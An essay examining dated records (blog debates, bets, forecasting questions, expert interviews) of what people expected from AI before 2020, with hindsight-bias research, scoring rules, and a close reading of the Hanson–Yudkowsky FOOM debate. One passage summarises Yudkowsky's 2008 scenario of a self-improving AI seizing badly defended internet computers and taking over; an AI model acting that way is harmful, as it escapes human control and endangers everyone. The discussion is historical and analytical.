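# Old forum comments, bets and forecasting questions as evidence of what people expected from AI before 2020

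## What hindsight does to memory, and what a dated record can correct

In the 2000s and 2010s, a fairly small number of researchers, economists, bloggers and philanthropists argued in public about how soon artificial intelligence (AI) might match people intellectually, and whether that would end badly. They commented on blogs, made bets with each other, entered probabilities on forecasting sites and published their reasons for giving money away. Much of this survives with its original date.

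The old material matters because people now disagree about what they and their opponents expected. AI has repeatedly exceeded people's forecasts. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute gathered predictions from subject experts and from "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. After a few surprises of that size, people commonly argue by saying "we told you so" or "you said this was impossible". Both are claims about what somebody used to believe, and memory of past beliefs is unreliable.

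A contemporaneous record is a statement of belief that was recorded and dated before the outcome. A later reconstruction is an account, given after the outcome, of what someone had expected or what their view had implied.

### The experiments

Hindsight bias is people's tendency, once they know an outcome, to overestimate how foreseeable it was or how strongly they had expected it. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff ran the founding experiments. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003), he gave Israeli students a passage of about 150 words on an event they probably did not know, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, followed by four possible outcomes. One group estimated the probability of each outcome from the passage alone. Four other groups read the same passage with an added sentence that presented one of the outcomes as what had really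 happened. Each group was given a different outcome, so the sentence was false for three of the four.

Across six runs using four different events, the extra sentence raised the probability readers gave to the outcome it named in all 24 comparisons, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. In one run, students who knew no outcome gave a British victory a probability of 33.8%, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57.2%. False endings also raised estimates. Students who read that the Gurkhas had won gave that outcome 38.4%, compared with 21.3% from those who knew no outcome.

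If the Gurkhas won, they were probably stronger than the passage suggests, so a sensible reader might revise upward. Fischhoff granted that some of the change could be real learning, but two further experiments found errors that are much harder to excuse. In one, 80 students read an outcome and were asked to answer as they would have without knowing it. Their estimates for that outcome were still 9.2 points higher than those of students who did not know it. In the other, 94 students guessed how students elsewhere who did not know the outcome had answered. Those who knew the outcome guessed 8.7 points higher than those who did not. This last result is the most relevant to AI, where people are at least as keen to say what their opponents believed as what they believed themselves.

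None of these students had made a forecast that they could misremember. Fischhoff and Beyth tested memory for actual forecasts in *I Knew It Would Happen* (1974; journal version 1975), using President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union. Before each trip, students gave probabilities for fifteen possible outcomes, such as Nixon meeting Mao at least once or the Americans and Soviets agreeing on a joint space programme. Afterwards, the experimenters asked the same students, who had not been warned, to write down those probabilities again as best they could remember. Then the students marked which events they believed had happened.

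About three-quarters of the students generally remembered giving higher probabilities than they really had to the events they thought had happened. The share was 67% when they recalled their forecasts after two weeks and 84% after three to six months. The effect was weak for events that had not happened, where 57% of students generally remembered giving lower probabilities than they had, which is within the range of chance. Many students missed the second session, so the samples are small. The students had also largely forgotten their surprises. A tenth of the events to which they had originally given no chance happened, as far as the students knew, but in their remembered forecasts very few events below 30% had happened.

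Fischhoff and Beyth also questioned students who had never made a forecast and had to reconstruct what they would have said, and the hindsight bias looked much the same. So writing a forecast down seems to do little for the forecaster's memory, and the record helps only if someone goes back and reads it.

*A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) pooled 95 studies and found a mean difference of 0.39 standard deviations between people who knew an outcome and people who did not. On a bell curve, that puts about 65% of those who knew the outcome above the average of those who did not. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) pooled 122 studies and described the overall effect as small, with a correlation of 0.17. That converts to roughly 0.35 standard deviations, close to the later estimate. The 2004 analysis also found that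 the bias was smaller for real events and case histories than for almanac-style trivia.

Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's second experiment have had mixed results. Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, ran it with 890 people and found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, ran it with 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference, with a pooled estimate of only 0.12. The Brazilian result concerns strangers reading about obscure events, so it doesn't undermine the Nixon finding about people's own forecasts. It is still a reason not to overstate the bias, which is a modest average tendency and can't show that a particular person's memory of a particular argument is false.

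Expertise does not seem to be a cure. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who spent years collecting predictions from political experts, found that they routinely misremembered the probabilities they had given, as Menand recounts in *Everybody's an Expert*, an essay in The New Yorker. Nor does knowing about the problem. Fischhoff's own retrospective, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), concludes that warning people has no discernible effect, though helping them to reconstruct their earlier perspective might. This is awkward for the AI argument in particular, because its participants knew the literature. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer who did most to popularise the idea that advanced AI could kill everyone, described the Gurkha experiment to blog readers in *Hindsight bias*. (He credited it to Fischhoff and Beyth, which is the Nixon paper.)

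Learning about one thing can distort a person's memory of what they forecast about another. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating*, a follow-up to a 2023 study by Groß, Kreis, Blank and Pachur, reports that the earlier study found people's recollections of their estimates also shifted when they learned the true values for other items in the same domain. If this carries over to forecasts about AI, a person who has watched chatbots improve may misremember what they once thought about robots.

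### Four kinds of record

The surviving evidence of what people expected from AI comes mostly from comments, bets, forecasting questions and grant rationales, which differ a good deal as evidence. A comment is any post in a discussion. A forecasting question is a precisely worded question on a site where users enter probabilities, and a grant rationale is a funder's published explanation of why it gave money.

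| Record | Date | Wording | Precision | Cost of being wrong | How it arose, how readers find it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment | The site stamps it | The author can often edit or delete it | Usually low ("soon", "unlikely") | Some embarrassment, if anyone remembers | Somebody wrote it in passing; somebody else digs it up later, usually to make a point |
| Bet | Secure if the parties posted the terms | Both sides agreed it | High about the event; the odds give only a bound on belief | Money and a public loss | Needs two people who disagree and trust each other to pay; the winner has reason to advertise it |
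| Forecasting question | The site stamps each forecast | Written rules, sometimes with later clarifications | High: a number on a defined event | Points and rank | Somebody thought the question worth asking; hits and misses sit in one archive |
| Grant rationale | Publication date, which may trail the decision | The funder controls the page | Mixed: prose reasons, occasionally a probability | Money spent badly, and credibility | An institution explains itself to outsiders; it stays on the funder's site |

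People tend to neglect how the evidence was selected. A forecasting archive keeps questions about events that never happened alongside questions about events that did. Old forum comments resurface when someone who already knows the outcome finds one that now seems prophetic or foolish and posts it, leaving out thousands of others. A genuine, reliably dated quotation can therefore be weak evidence of what a group believed, even when it is excellent evidence of what one person wrote.

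Grant rationales have a different weakness. Unless the funder wrote down a probability, it is hard to tell from the size of a grant how likely the funder thought the outcome was. A funder who thinks a disaster has a 5% chance of happening may reasonably spend millions on preventing it, so a large grant doesn't necessarily show conviction.

### Reading a probability off a bet

Bets have a special standing among these people. A page on LessWrong, the forum where much of the argument took place, treats betting on one's beliefs as a virtue. On this view, anyone offered a bet should either take it, since they expect to profit, or change their stated belief until the bet no longer looks profitable. The page allows for exceptions, such as doubt about whether the other side will pay, and stresses resolution criteria, the written rules that decide who has won.

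The odds then put a bound on what the bettor believes. Suppose someone stakes *a* to win *b* on an event not happening, and let *p* be the probability they give to the event. They gain *b* with probability 1 − *p* and lose *a* with probability *p*, so the bet breaks even or better when

(1 − *p*)*b* − *pa* ≥ 0, which rearranges to *p* ≤ *b*/(*a* + *b*).

A person who offers 20 to 1 against an event, risking $20 to win $1, implies that its probability is at most 1/21, or about 4.8%, and whoever takes the other side implies that it is at least that high.

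Odds of 20 to 1 against an event only bound what each bettor believed, though people often quote them as an estimate. The person offering those odds might think the event has one chance in a million, and the person taking them might put it at 5% or 95%. To narrow either range, one needs to know which odds each person refused, and hardly anyone records that.

The algebra also holds only if both parties care only about the money, value a dollar the same whatever the outcome, and expect to be paid if they win. A blogger may accept slightly bad odds for the publicity, and a cautious person may turn down good ones. Interest and who pays first also affect the calculation when a bet runs for decades or concerns the end of the world.

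### Scoring a forecast

Users of a forecasting site state their probabilities, so readers don't have to infer them, but the numbers may not be sincere. Metaculus's *Scores FAQ* explains why the scoring method matters. Suppose a site awarded points equal to the probability a user gave to whatever happened. For the question "will this die land on six?", a user who believes the true probability of 17% would average 0.72 points by saying so and 0.80 by saying 5%, so the rule rewards exaggeration. Under a "proper" scoring rule, users get the best expected score by reporting what they believe.

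The best-known proper rule comes from a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. In its usual modern form for yes-or-no questions, the Brier score is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), averaged over questions:

*B* = (1/*n*) Σ (*pᵢ* − *xᵢ*)².

A Brier score of zero is perfect, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. The rule is proper, which means that forecasters get their best expected score by announcing the probability they believe. If someone believes *q* but announces *p*, their expected score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which simplifies to (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). Only the first term depends on *p*, and it is zero when *p* = *q*.

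Metaculus bases its scores on logarithms, which penalize confident errors more harshly, but the incentive is the same. It also records the exact time of every forecast and publishes a "community prediction", the median of users' forecasts. The site is therefore a good source for what its users collectively thought on a given day, but a worse one for what any individual thought, since the median can be 30% even if nobody believed 30%. A single question is also weak evidence of anyone's skill, because an event correctly given a 10% chance will still happen a tenth of the time.

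### What a date leaves open

Even when a record's words are authentic and its date is certain, the reader knows how things turned out, and that knowledge can affect which sentence they quote and what they decide it meant.

Fischhoff's first experiment shows that knowing an outcome can change how relevant a fact seems. Students read the same passage, estimated probabilities, and rated the relevance of each fact on a seven-point scale. One fact was that the British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". In one class, students who knew no outcome rated it 4.28 on average, compared with 5.78 for those told that the British had won and 4.11 for those told that the Gurkhas had won. The line describes an army learning from its mistakes if the British won, but is only a detail if they lost.

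Readers are apt to treat old writing about AI the same way. A long post from 2008 may contain a vivid example, two hedges and an aside about what would change the author's mind. After a decade of language models, a critic remembers the example, while an admirer remembers the aside. It helps to read the whole thread and to look for what the author got wrong in the same week. The most useful check is probably to ask what a reader at the time would have bet on after reading the post, although none of these checks can remove our knowledge of what happened later.

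### How soon, and how dangerous

Much of the disagreement over who expected what comes from confusing a person's timeline with their belief about whether AI would be dangerous. A timeline is a person's probability distribution over the date at which some level of AI arrives.

The clearest demonstration is more recent than the old records. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute had 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics (nine of them superforecasters) read and argue for eight weeks. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that both groups expected AI to outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the worried. Their medians for an existential catastrophe caused by AI (extinction or a collapse with no recovery) by the same date were 0.12% and 20%. The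 groups looked hard for questions resolving by 2030 that might bring their views closer, but one of the best they found would close about 5% of the gap.

So a decade of fast AI progress does not by itself show that the people who were afraid were right. The 2022 tournament is consistent with this. Participants' accuracy on the 38 questions that had resolved, which covered AI and other subjects, had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risk.

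"Pessimist" here means someone who gives a substantial probability to advanced AI causing a catastrophe, and "optimist" someone who gives it a low one. The Forecasting Research Institute uses "more pessimistic" in a different sense in its account of the tournament, applying it to superforecasters because they expected slower progress on AI tests, even though they made up most of the group sceptical of AI danger. When asked about a wider set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, the 2023 sceptics gave a probability of 30% and the worried group 40%, so most of their disagreement was about this century.

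An optimist may think that advanced AI is centuries away, or that it is close and manageable. Rapid progress is strong evidence against the first belief but hardly affects the second. A pessimist may also expect to die of old age long before advanced AI arrives. An old comment that reads "not in my lifetime" therefore shows its author's timeline, but not whether they thought advanced AI would be manageable.

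## The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate and the LessWrong expert interviews, 2008 to 2012

In late 2008 Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky spent about a month debating on a blog how advanced AI would arrive. They hardly argued about timelines, since both thought it would probably come this century and neither would name a decade. Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, expected machine intelligence to speed up the whole economy, with the gains spread over many firms and owners. He also bet money on how AI would arrive. Yudkowsky, whose Singularity Institute hoped to build a superhuman AI itself, expected one AI to overtake everyone else within weeks or even hours.

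Both men then posted on the blog Overcoming Bias. The institute later renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and collected the posts in a book, Hanson and Yudkowsky's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). The book is a very good contemporaneous record because each post is dated and followed by the two men's comments, though MIRI made minor updates and corrections and left out other readers' comments. The debate has an iconic status among transhumanists, like that of the Scopes trial, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

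### One AI or a whole economy

Hanson opened on 12 November with an imaginary company called UberTool, which owns a set of tools that help to improve one another and plans to keep the improvements to itself until it can "take over the world". He asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. The next day he gave the real example of Douglas Engelbart, who understood in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and videoconferencing to an astonished audience, but he then lost most of his funding and the team dispersed. On 15 November Hanson explained this by arguing that useful tools need "thousands of small insights that usually accumulate from a large community". He saw no reason why a small team of AI minds would be an exception.

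Yudkowsky stated his claim most clearly on 1 December. He expected "a fast, local increase in capability", or "AI go FOOM". He used "fast" to mean weeks or hours rather than years or decades. "FOOM" meant an AI far more intelligent than anything around it, which could quickly produce technology that would take humans decades to develop.

Yudkowsky's argument rested on feedback. If a bond pays *m* a year and its owner spends the interest, total returns grow in a straight line, *y* = *mt*. If the owner reinvests the interest, growth depends on what has already accumulated, so d*y*/d*t* = *my*, and the solution is the exponential *y* = *e*ᵐᵗ. Human researchers, whose brains stay much the same, already produce roughly exponential progress. An AI that could rewrite the algorithms it thinks with would add another loop, so Yudkowsky saw no reason for progress to stay on the same curve. In *Hard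 Takeoff*, on 2 December, he mentioned d*y*/d*t* = *e*ʸ as an illustration. Starting from *y* = 0, its solution is *y* = −ln(1 − *t*), which reaches infinity at *t* = 1. He had written the day before that nobody could really describe a self-improving AI by solving such equations. He believed that self-improvement would either peter out or explode, because steady growth in between would need an exactly right rate of diminishing returns.

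Hanson thought machine intelligence would most likely come from a different technology, "ems", which are scanned human brains running on computers. He described a world transformed by them in *Emulations Go Foom* on 22 November. He wasn't frightened of ems, and when he wrapped up on 7 December he argued that they would refrain from exterminating humans mainly because doing so would threaten the institutions that kept the peace among ems. He wanted AI developers to show, perhaps through insurance, that they could pay for any harm their creations did, much as he thought owners of pit bulls should. He was an optimist in the sense that he thought advanced AI was manageable, and his reasons didn't depend on its being far away.

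### What they wrote about how to build it

Most of this could not be tested in 2008, and much of it still can't be. Both men also made firm claims about smaller matters, and some of these have held up much better than others.

Hanson's worst judgment was about Cyc, Douglas Lenat's long-running project to give a computer common sense by entering facts by hand as logical statements. In *I Heart Cyc*, on 1 December 2008, Hanson praised its "truly spectacular size, scope, and integration" and thought that, if Lenat was anywhere near right about the importance of knowledge, serious AI projects would want to import it. Yudkowsky replied in the comments that Cyc consisted "almost entirely of fake knowledge", and that he wouldn't fear it even if a million programmers worked on it with a computer the size of a moon. Leading AI developers have never needed Cyc. Hanson also wrote in the same post, in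 a sentence quoted less often, that Cyc "gives little cause for optimism for human-level AI anytime soon", which readers who know only of his praise would probably not expect.

Yudkowsky's equivalent came six days later, in *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*. He recalled that when somebody asked whether he was using neural networks, he answered, "I think emphatically not." He then listed five proposals for building AI without understanding intelligence. The first was to raise enough money for a supercomputer as fast as the brain and run the best available neural network algorithms on it. He granted that two others, duplicating a brain and simulating evolution, would eventually work with enough resources. He did not say the same of the first, which is by far the closest of the five to what AI companies later did.

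Yudkowsky also objected that nobody could expect anything good from an AI they didn't understand: "For all you knew, the AI would go out and slaughter orphans." The success of neural networks doesn't refute this objection. Hanson gave readers no more reason to expect a system like ChatGPT. In *Shared AI Wins*, published the day before Yudkowsky's post, he had written that the idea of getting human-level intelligence "by just feeding raw data into the right math-inspired architecture is pure fantasy".

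What Yudkowsky wrote about computing power on 2 December can be quoted as evidence either that he ignored hardware or that he didn't. Critics love a comment in which he suspected that one could build a roughly human-level mind on a desktop computer of the day, "or maybe even a desktop computer from 1996". He called this "a very rough eyeball estimate, no real numbers behind it". In *Hard Takeoff*, posted the same day, he wrote that in the growth of human intelligence software improvements "almost certainly completely dominate hardware". Yet that post also describes an AI that improves too slowly to matter until it takes over badly defended computers on the internet, or rents more. Ten thousand times the computing power might speed up its self-improvement only tenfold, but Yudkowsky thought this could be enough to set off an intelligence explosion.

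### The 2023 grading

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, by the pseudonymous LessWrong user 1a3orn (2023), is the most careful attempt to score the debate. Both men wrote so much that choosing quotations freely would invite cherry-picking, so 1a3orn used only the MIRI book, which includes the blog posts, the transcript of a 2011 in-person debate at the trading firm Jane Street, and later essays by both men. 1a3orn considered only claims on which strong evidence had since emerged, and asked for each whether the previous fifteen years would have surprised a follower of Hanson or a follower of Yudkowsky more.

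The table gives the results, with each claim worded so that Yudkowsky agrees with it. (The transformer is the neural network design behind today's language models. AlphaGo Zero was a 2017 program that learned Go without studying any human games.)

| Claim | 1a3orn's verdict | Main evidence offered |
|---|---|---|
| Cyc is not a promising route to AI | Yudkowsky | Modern systems outclass Cyc and don't use its knowledge |
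| AI will come before brain emulations | Yudkowsky, by a little | AI has advanced and emulation hasn't, but both men held very broad timelines |
| AIs won't easily exchange what they have learned | Hanson | Developers reuse and combine parts of trained networks |
| Improving one AI project won't help others much | Hanson | A better transformer would help with speech, text and images |
| Algorithms matter much more than computing power | Hanson | Computing power for training doubled about every six months from 2012 to 2020 |
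| Human knowledge matters little beside the right architecture | Unclear | AlphaGo Zero did without it; language models depend on it |
| Simple architectures will generalise widely | Unclear | They do, but Yudkowsky may never have predicted it |

Overall, 1a3orn put Hanson a little ahead, but thought a reader could reasonably conclude anything from a draw to a clear win for Hanson. Finding clear predictions in 700 pages was painful, and it led 1a3orn to think that people should probably ignore anyone who boasts of a great track record without pointing to specific predictions.

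The row on computing power affects this result most, and it relies on a late source. Hanson wrote little about hardware in 2008. The passage that makes him look prescient dates from 2011, when he argued that AI succeeds once hardware is cheap enough "to implement old methods more vigorously". In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet set off the deep learning boom, largely because its developers had written their code for graphics chips and could make the network much bigger. Hanson's argument still came a year before AlexNet, but it isn't quite a forecast from 2008.

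To judge who would have been more surprised, a grader has to compare the probability of the evidence if Hanson was right with its probability if Yudkowsky was right. Neither man gave either number, so the grader has to make up both. Hanson had noticed this problem during the debate, when Yudkowsky posted a list of the inventor Ray Kurzweil's old predictions. Hanson commented that to score them, one would want a probability for each item and somebody else's forecast of the same things, and that without these, readers were "stuck trying to guess".

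The book provides a check on one of Yudkowsky's later recollections. In a discussion with the AI researcher Richard Ngo years afterwards, he recalled telling Hanson that humans have a visual cortex but no "Car Design Cortex", and can design cars anyway. He cited this as evidence that he had expected general-purpose systems like GPT-3, while Hanson had expected a separate system for each task. 1a3orn searched the book for "car", "automobile" and "cortex" and couldn't find the argument, though Yudkowsky may have made it elsewhere or in a comment that MIRI didn't reprint. In the nearest passage, from 3 December 2008, he compared an AI with human-like skill in only one field to an economy that could manufacture toasters but not light bulbs, and doubted that anyone could get human-like biology research out of a machine that couldn't learn many other jobs. This passage shows that he predicted breadth.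 It is much less clear that he predicted a simple design would provide it, and that was the part of his recollection that made GPT-3 seem to prove him right.

The toaster post, *Permitted Possibilities and Locality*, also lists outcomes that would count against Yudkowsky, which none of 1a3orn's headings covers. In one, programmers with only partial insight build a mind that does a number of tasks well but can't improve itself, and they improve it fairly smoothly, perhaps as far as average human ability. He thought this less likely than a runaway and wrote that it "would count as a hit against me to some degree". It is a fair description of how language models developed. He also said that such a mind should not keep improving smoothly past the level of a very intelligent human without an intelligence explosion. That remains open in December 2026. AI now does part of the research that improves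 it, so the loop he described exists, but no system has yet foomed by his definition.

### One claim, scored twice

Graders of the third row in the table, on exchanging what AIs have learned, have reached opposite verdicts from the same text. Yudkowsky argued on 3 December 2008 that AIs would find it hard to trade "cognitive content", meaning learned concepts and skills as opposed to raw data. If he was right, whichever AI improved fastest would keep its gains, and a local jump would become more plausible. The passage contains at least four claims:

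1. AI designs are so diverse that nobody can plug one program's knowledge into another.
2. Even two programs with the same code would struggle. If each had formed its own concept of an apple, "their thoughts are effectively written in a different language".
3. Developers will therefore find it easier to start from a standard set of examples and "redo all the cognitive work of learning".
4. Programs designed for the purpose, within one family of code, might manage to trade.

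Hanson replied on 6 December that almost every new technology first appears in a wide variety of styles and then converges. Steam-powered cars, for example, were once a serious option. He thought AI would converge too, and that developers who shared standards would accumulate content that those working alone couldn't match.

1a3orn scored this for Hanson without much hesitation. AI converged first on neural networks and then largely on the transformer, so the diversity described in the first claim mostly disappeared. Developers build other applications on the internal encodings of trained text models such as BERT, and they adapt language models to handle images. They can even average the weights of two differently fine-tuned image generators and get a sensible blend, which would be surprising if the two networks represented information in incompatible ways.

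Several readers who replied to 1a3orn would have judged it in Yudkowsky's favor. They pointed out that averaging works when the networks share a starting point and the early part of their training, so it looks more like the exception in the fourth claim than a refutation of the second. Nobody can easily combine a language model that has learned fact X with another that has learned fact Y to produce one that has learned both. Developers mostly train each new model afresh on a huge standard body of text, which matches the third claim almost exactly. One commenter thought that the amount AI developers throw away would be "very surprising on Robin's model".

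Researchers had also averaged the weights of language models, and hobbyists were training small open models on text written by GPT-4. Training on another model's output is a form of distillation, and it transfers skill between models without either having access to the other's internals. Hanson's supporters can call this trade in cognitive content, while Yudkowsky's can say that the second model is redoing the work of learning from better examples. The 2008 text doesn't settle the question, because neither man had said what would count as a trade.

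Yudkowsky seems to have been closer to right on the narrow question of whether one AI can absorb another's concepts directly. But he raised it to argue that improvements would stay with whoever made them, and on that Hanson seems to have been much closer, since methods and skills have spread quickly between developers.

### Gwern's reading and other objections

Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist who had followed Yudkowsky's work since about 2003, had come to nearly the opposite conclusion in 2022, in a reply to a critic of Yudkowsky's overall record. Gwern was amazed that anyone could think a decade of deep learning vindicated Hanson. In Gwern's summary, developers had written very simple, generic designs in a few dozen lines of code, and these had taken over entire subfields. Large general models had beaten the small specialised ones that Hanson favoured. They ran on vastly more computing power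 and were steadily becoming more like agents. Gwern said that this was, in short, what Yudkowsky had expected.

Some of Gwern's argument fits what Hanson and Yudkowsky wrote in 2008. The toaster passage supports the point about general models, and Hanson's preference for Cyc and for accumulating small contributions is hard to reconcile with a few dozen lines of code. The point about computing power is harder to accept, because Yudkowsky had suggested that a 1996 desktop might be enough. Gwern also argued that Yudkowsky never said neural networks couldn't work, only that they would be extremely dangerous when they did. The December 2008 post partly supports this, since it contains the warning about slaughtered orphans, but it also treats the neural network plan as a way of avoiding the real problem. The critic Gwern was replying to conceded that Cyc was a dead end and that Hanson had overrated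 separate modules, but still thought Hanson was closer to being right about computing power and data.

1a3orn's readers also disagreed about hardware. One imagined sending either modern graphics chips or modern research papers back to 2008, and expected the papers to get people further. Another observed that a laptop can run a good language model once somebody has trained it, and concluded that thinking takes much less computation than finding the right program. 1a3orn replied that the models that fit on a laptop were much weaker than the best ones, and that nobody could train them there. Yudkowsky later said, in his discussion with Ngo, that progress had needed huge amounts of computing because of the researchers' "cognitive limitations". That could be true, but no result from the past fifteen years could count against it.

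Another complaint was that 1a3orn had made Hanson's views seem too modern. On this reading, Hanson thought intelligence would need custom engineering for many separate skills, which was why he admired Cyc, and his view implied that deep learning couldn't work at all. A later reviewer argued that if people still disagree about how a prediction turned out once all the evidence is in, its author may have been doing something closer to astrology than forecasting.

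1a3orn's post also mentioned that Hanson put the chance of AI doom below 1% and Yudkowsky put it above 99%. One reader disputed this, recalling that Hanson had put the chance of human extinction within a year of human-level AI at about 30%. The two Hanson figures are compatible if he doesn't count being replaced by our machine descendants as doom, and 1a3orn amended the post to say that the two men seemed to mean different things by the word. The first figure alone could make Hanson look like an extreme optimist.

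### Kruel's interviews

Hanson and Yudkowsky were two unusual people. Alexander Kruel's interviews provide a wider sample. Kruel, who posted on LessWrong as XiXiDu, began emailing AI researchers and other academics in 2011. In the email, reproduced in *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series* (Gyrodiot, 2020), he explained that he was not a journalist and wanted to learn how academics saw the risks from AI, and he listed the people who had already taken part.

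AI Impacts counted 37 experts in *Kruel AI Interviews*. Kruel asked them all much the same questions, though the wording changed. His first question was by what years they would give a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of human-level AI, assuming that no global catastrophe halted progress. He asked early respondents about "human-level machine intelligence", and later ones about AI that could roughly match or beat people, "perhaps unevenly", at programming, engineering, mathematics and science.

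Only 20 of the 37 gave all three dates. Their medians were 2025, 2035 and 2070.

These numbers come from an unusual group. MIRI found 27 of the interviews detailed enough for a dataset, and AI Impacts classed 10 of those respondents as researchers on artificial general intelligence, 13 as other AI researchers, one as a futurist and three as none of these. Very few people in the field worked on general intelligence in 2011, and those who did presumably thought it could be built. The 17 who did not give a full set of dates may have had longer timelines or just disliked the question. One respondent, Pei Wang, objected to any talk of probability when Kruel asked about extinction.

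That question was about the probability of human extinction from "badly done" AI, which Kruel defined as AI that could modify itself and was not provably non-dangerous. Because nobody knew how to prove an AI non-dangerous, the definition covered nearly any self-modifying AI that people were likely to build. Most respondents still found extinction implausible. Among the answers that AI Impacts reprinted, in what it called an arbitrary selection, Brandon Rohrer gave less than 1%, Tim Finin 0.001 and Peter Gacs "near 1%". Pat Hayes wrote, "Zero. The whole idea is ludicrous." Michael Dyer, the exception, considered the loss of human dominance certain and thought we would avoid extinction only if "our robot masters" decided to keep some of us.

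Kruel asked respondents to suppose that the AI already existed, so they couldn't justify a low number by saying that it was centuries away. The interviews are therefore fairly good evidence that many AI researchers in 2011 and 2012 were optimistic about the danger itself. Their timelines have not been proved wrong so far. If the medians are taken at face value, a straight line between the first two gives a probability of about 15% that human-level AI arrives by the end of 2026. Whether it has arrived by then depends on how much weight one gives to the words "perhaps unevenly", since current systems are better than most professionals at some of the four listed activities and less reliable at others.

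### Shane Legg's forecasts

Kruel's best-known respondent was Shane Legg, who had co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010. In 2011 he gave human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. Asked about the chance of human extinction within about a year of human-level AI, he answered, "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and doubted that anybody had a good estimate. He ranked AI as his number one risk for the century, ahead of an engineered pathogen. On foom, he thought that the humans who understood a human-level AI would probably scale it up well beyond human level before it began improving itself. He didn't know how fast it would progress after that: "Could be very fast, could be impossible".

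On 31 December 2011 Legg restated his timeline on his blog as a log-normal distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long right tail, with a mean of 2028 and a mode of 2025. If the distribution starts at the date of the post, those figures imply a 10% chance by about 2021, 50% by about 2027 and 90% by about 2036. The first two dates are close to what he had told Kruel, but the last is 14 years earlier. Legg probably wasn't thinking hard about the tail on either occasion, so it would be unwise to rely on his 90% date.

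He also made a shorter-term forecast, whose date has now passed. He expected "an impressive proto-AGI within the next 8 years", that is, by the end of 2019. It would have basic vision, sound processing, movement control and language, nearly all of it learned, and it would solve a range of simple problems, including new ones.

When the forecast's eight years were up, a LessWrong commenter asked how close researchers had come, saying they had no idea themselves. Someone replied that rudimentary learned versions of each ability existed separately but that, as far as they knew, nobody had tried to combine them. In 2022 DeepMind released Gato, a single network that could hold a conversation, caption images, play Atari games and control a robot arm, and commenters returned to the thread. One found Gato "surprisingly close" to the forecast and guessed that someone who had really tried could have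 built a qualifying system in 2019. Another thought Gato confirmed the forecast, though three years late.

That is generous, because Gato doesn't process sound and came out in 2022, after the forecast's 2019 deadline. Hindsight bias may also have influenced the suggestion that someone could have done it in time. Still, in 2011 it was far from obvious that one learned system would do all this within a decade or so, and Legg had the direction right. His own company was trying to build such a system, which presumably helped.

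Legg still held to the 2028 date when TIME interviewed him in 2023. By his account, he had settled on it more than two decades earlier, while working as a software engineer, after reading Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He said the deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had both thought him "pretty crazy" but no longer did. The 2011 interviews confirm that he held the date by then, but the accounts of his earlier belief and his colleagues' opinions rest on his recollection. He also gave a 70% chance that by 2028 he and others would solve the problem of making such systems behave as intended, which is more optimistic than his answers to Kruel.

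More recently, Legg has distinguished "minimal AGI", which can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically do, from "full AGI", which can do everything human minds have managed, including creating new scientific theories and symphonies. He expects full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI. In an interview with the broadcaster Hannah Fry, reported in The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, he gave minimal AGI a 50% chance by 2028. By 25 November 2026 he had raised this to a provisional 65% chance before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot*.

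Legg has given the same date for 15 years, but the belief behind it has changed a great deal. Under his 2011 log-normal curve, if human-level AI had not arrived by late November 2026, it would have only about a 15% chance of arriving before 2028, because most of the probability the curve gave to the years before 2028 would already have passed. He now gives 65%. Part of the difference may come from the word "minimal", which sets a lower bar than some readings of "human-level". The rest presumably comes from what he has learned from watching AI since 2011.

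## Bets on when and how AI would arrive, 2002 to 2016

Legg took his date for human-level AI from a book by Ray Kurzweil. In 2002 Kurzweil bet Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, a date close to Legg's. It was the first bet on Long Bets, a public register run by the Long Now Foundation, a non-profit that promotes long-term thinking. Robin Hanson later made several bets about AI, mostly against people who expected it to transform work soon.

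### A Turing test by 2029

Alan Turing proposed in 1950 that judges should hold typed conversations with a computer and with people, and try to tell which was which. He left open how long they should talk and how expert the judges should be. Kurzweil and Kapor filled in these details in *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002). Three judges each spend two hours chatting with each of four candidates, one computer and three people they don't know. To pass, the computer must convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank the candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat those of at least two of the people.

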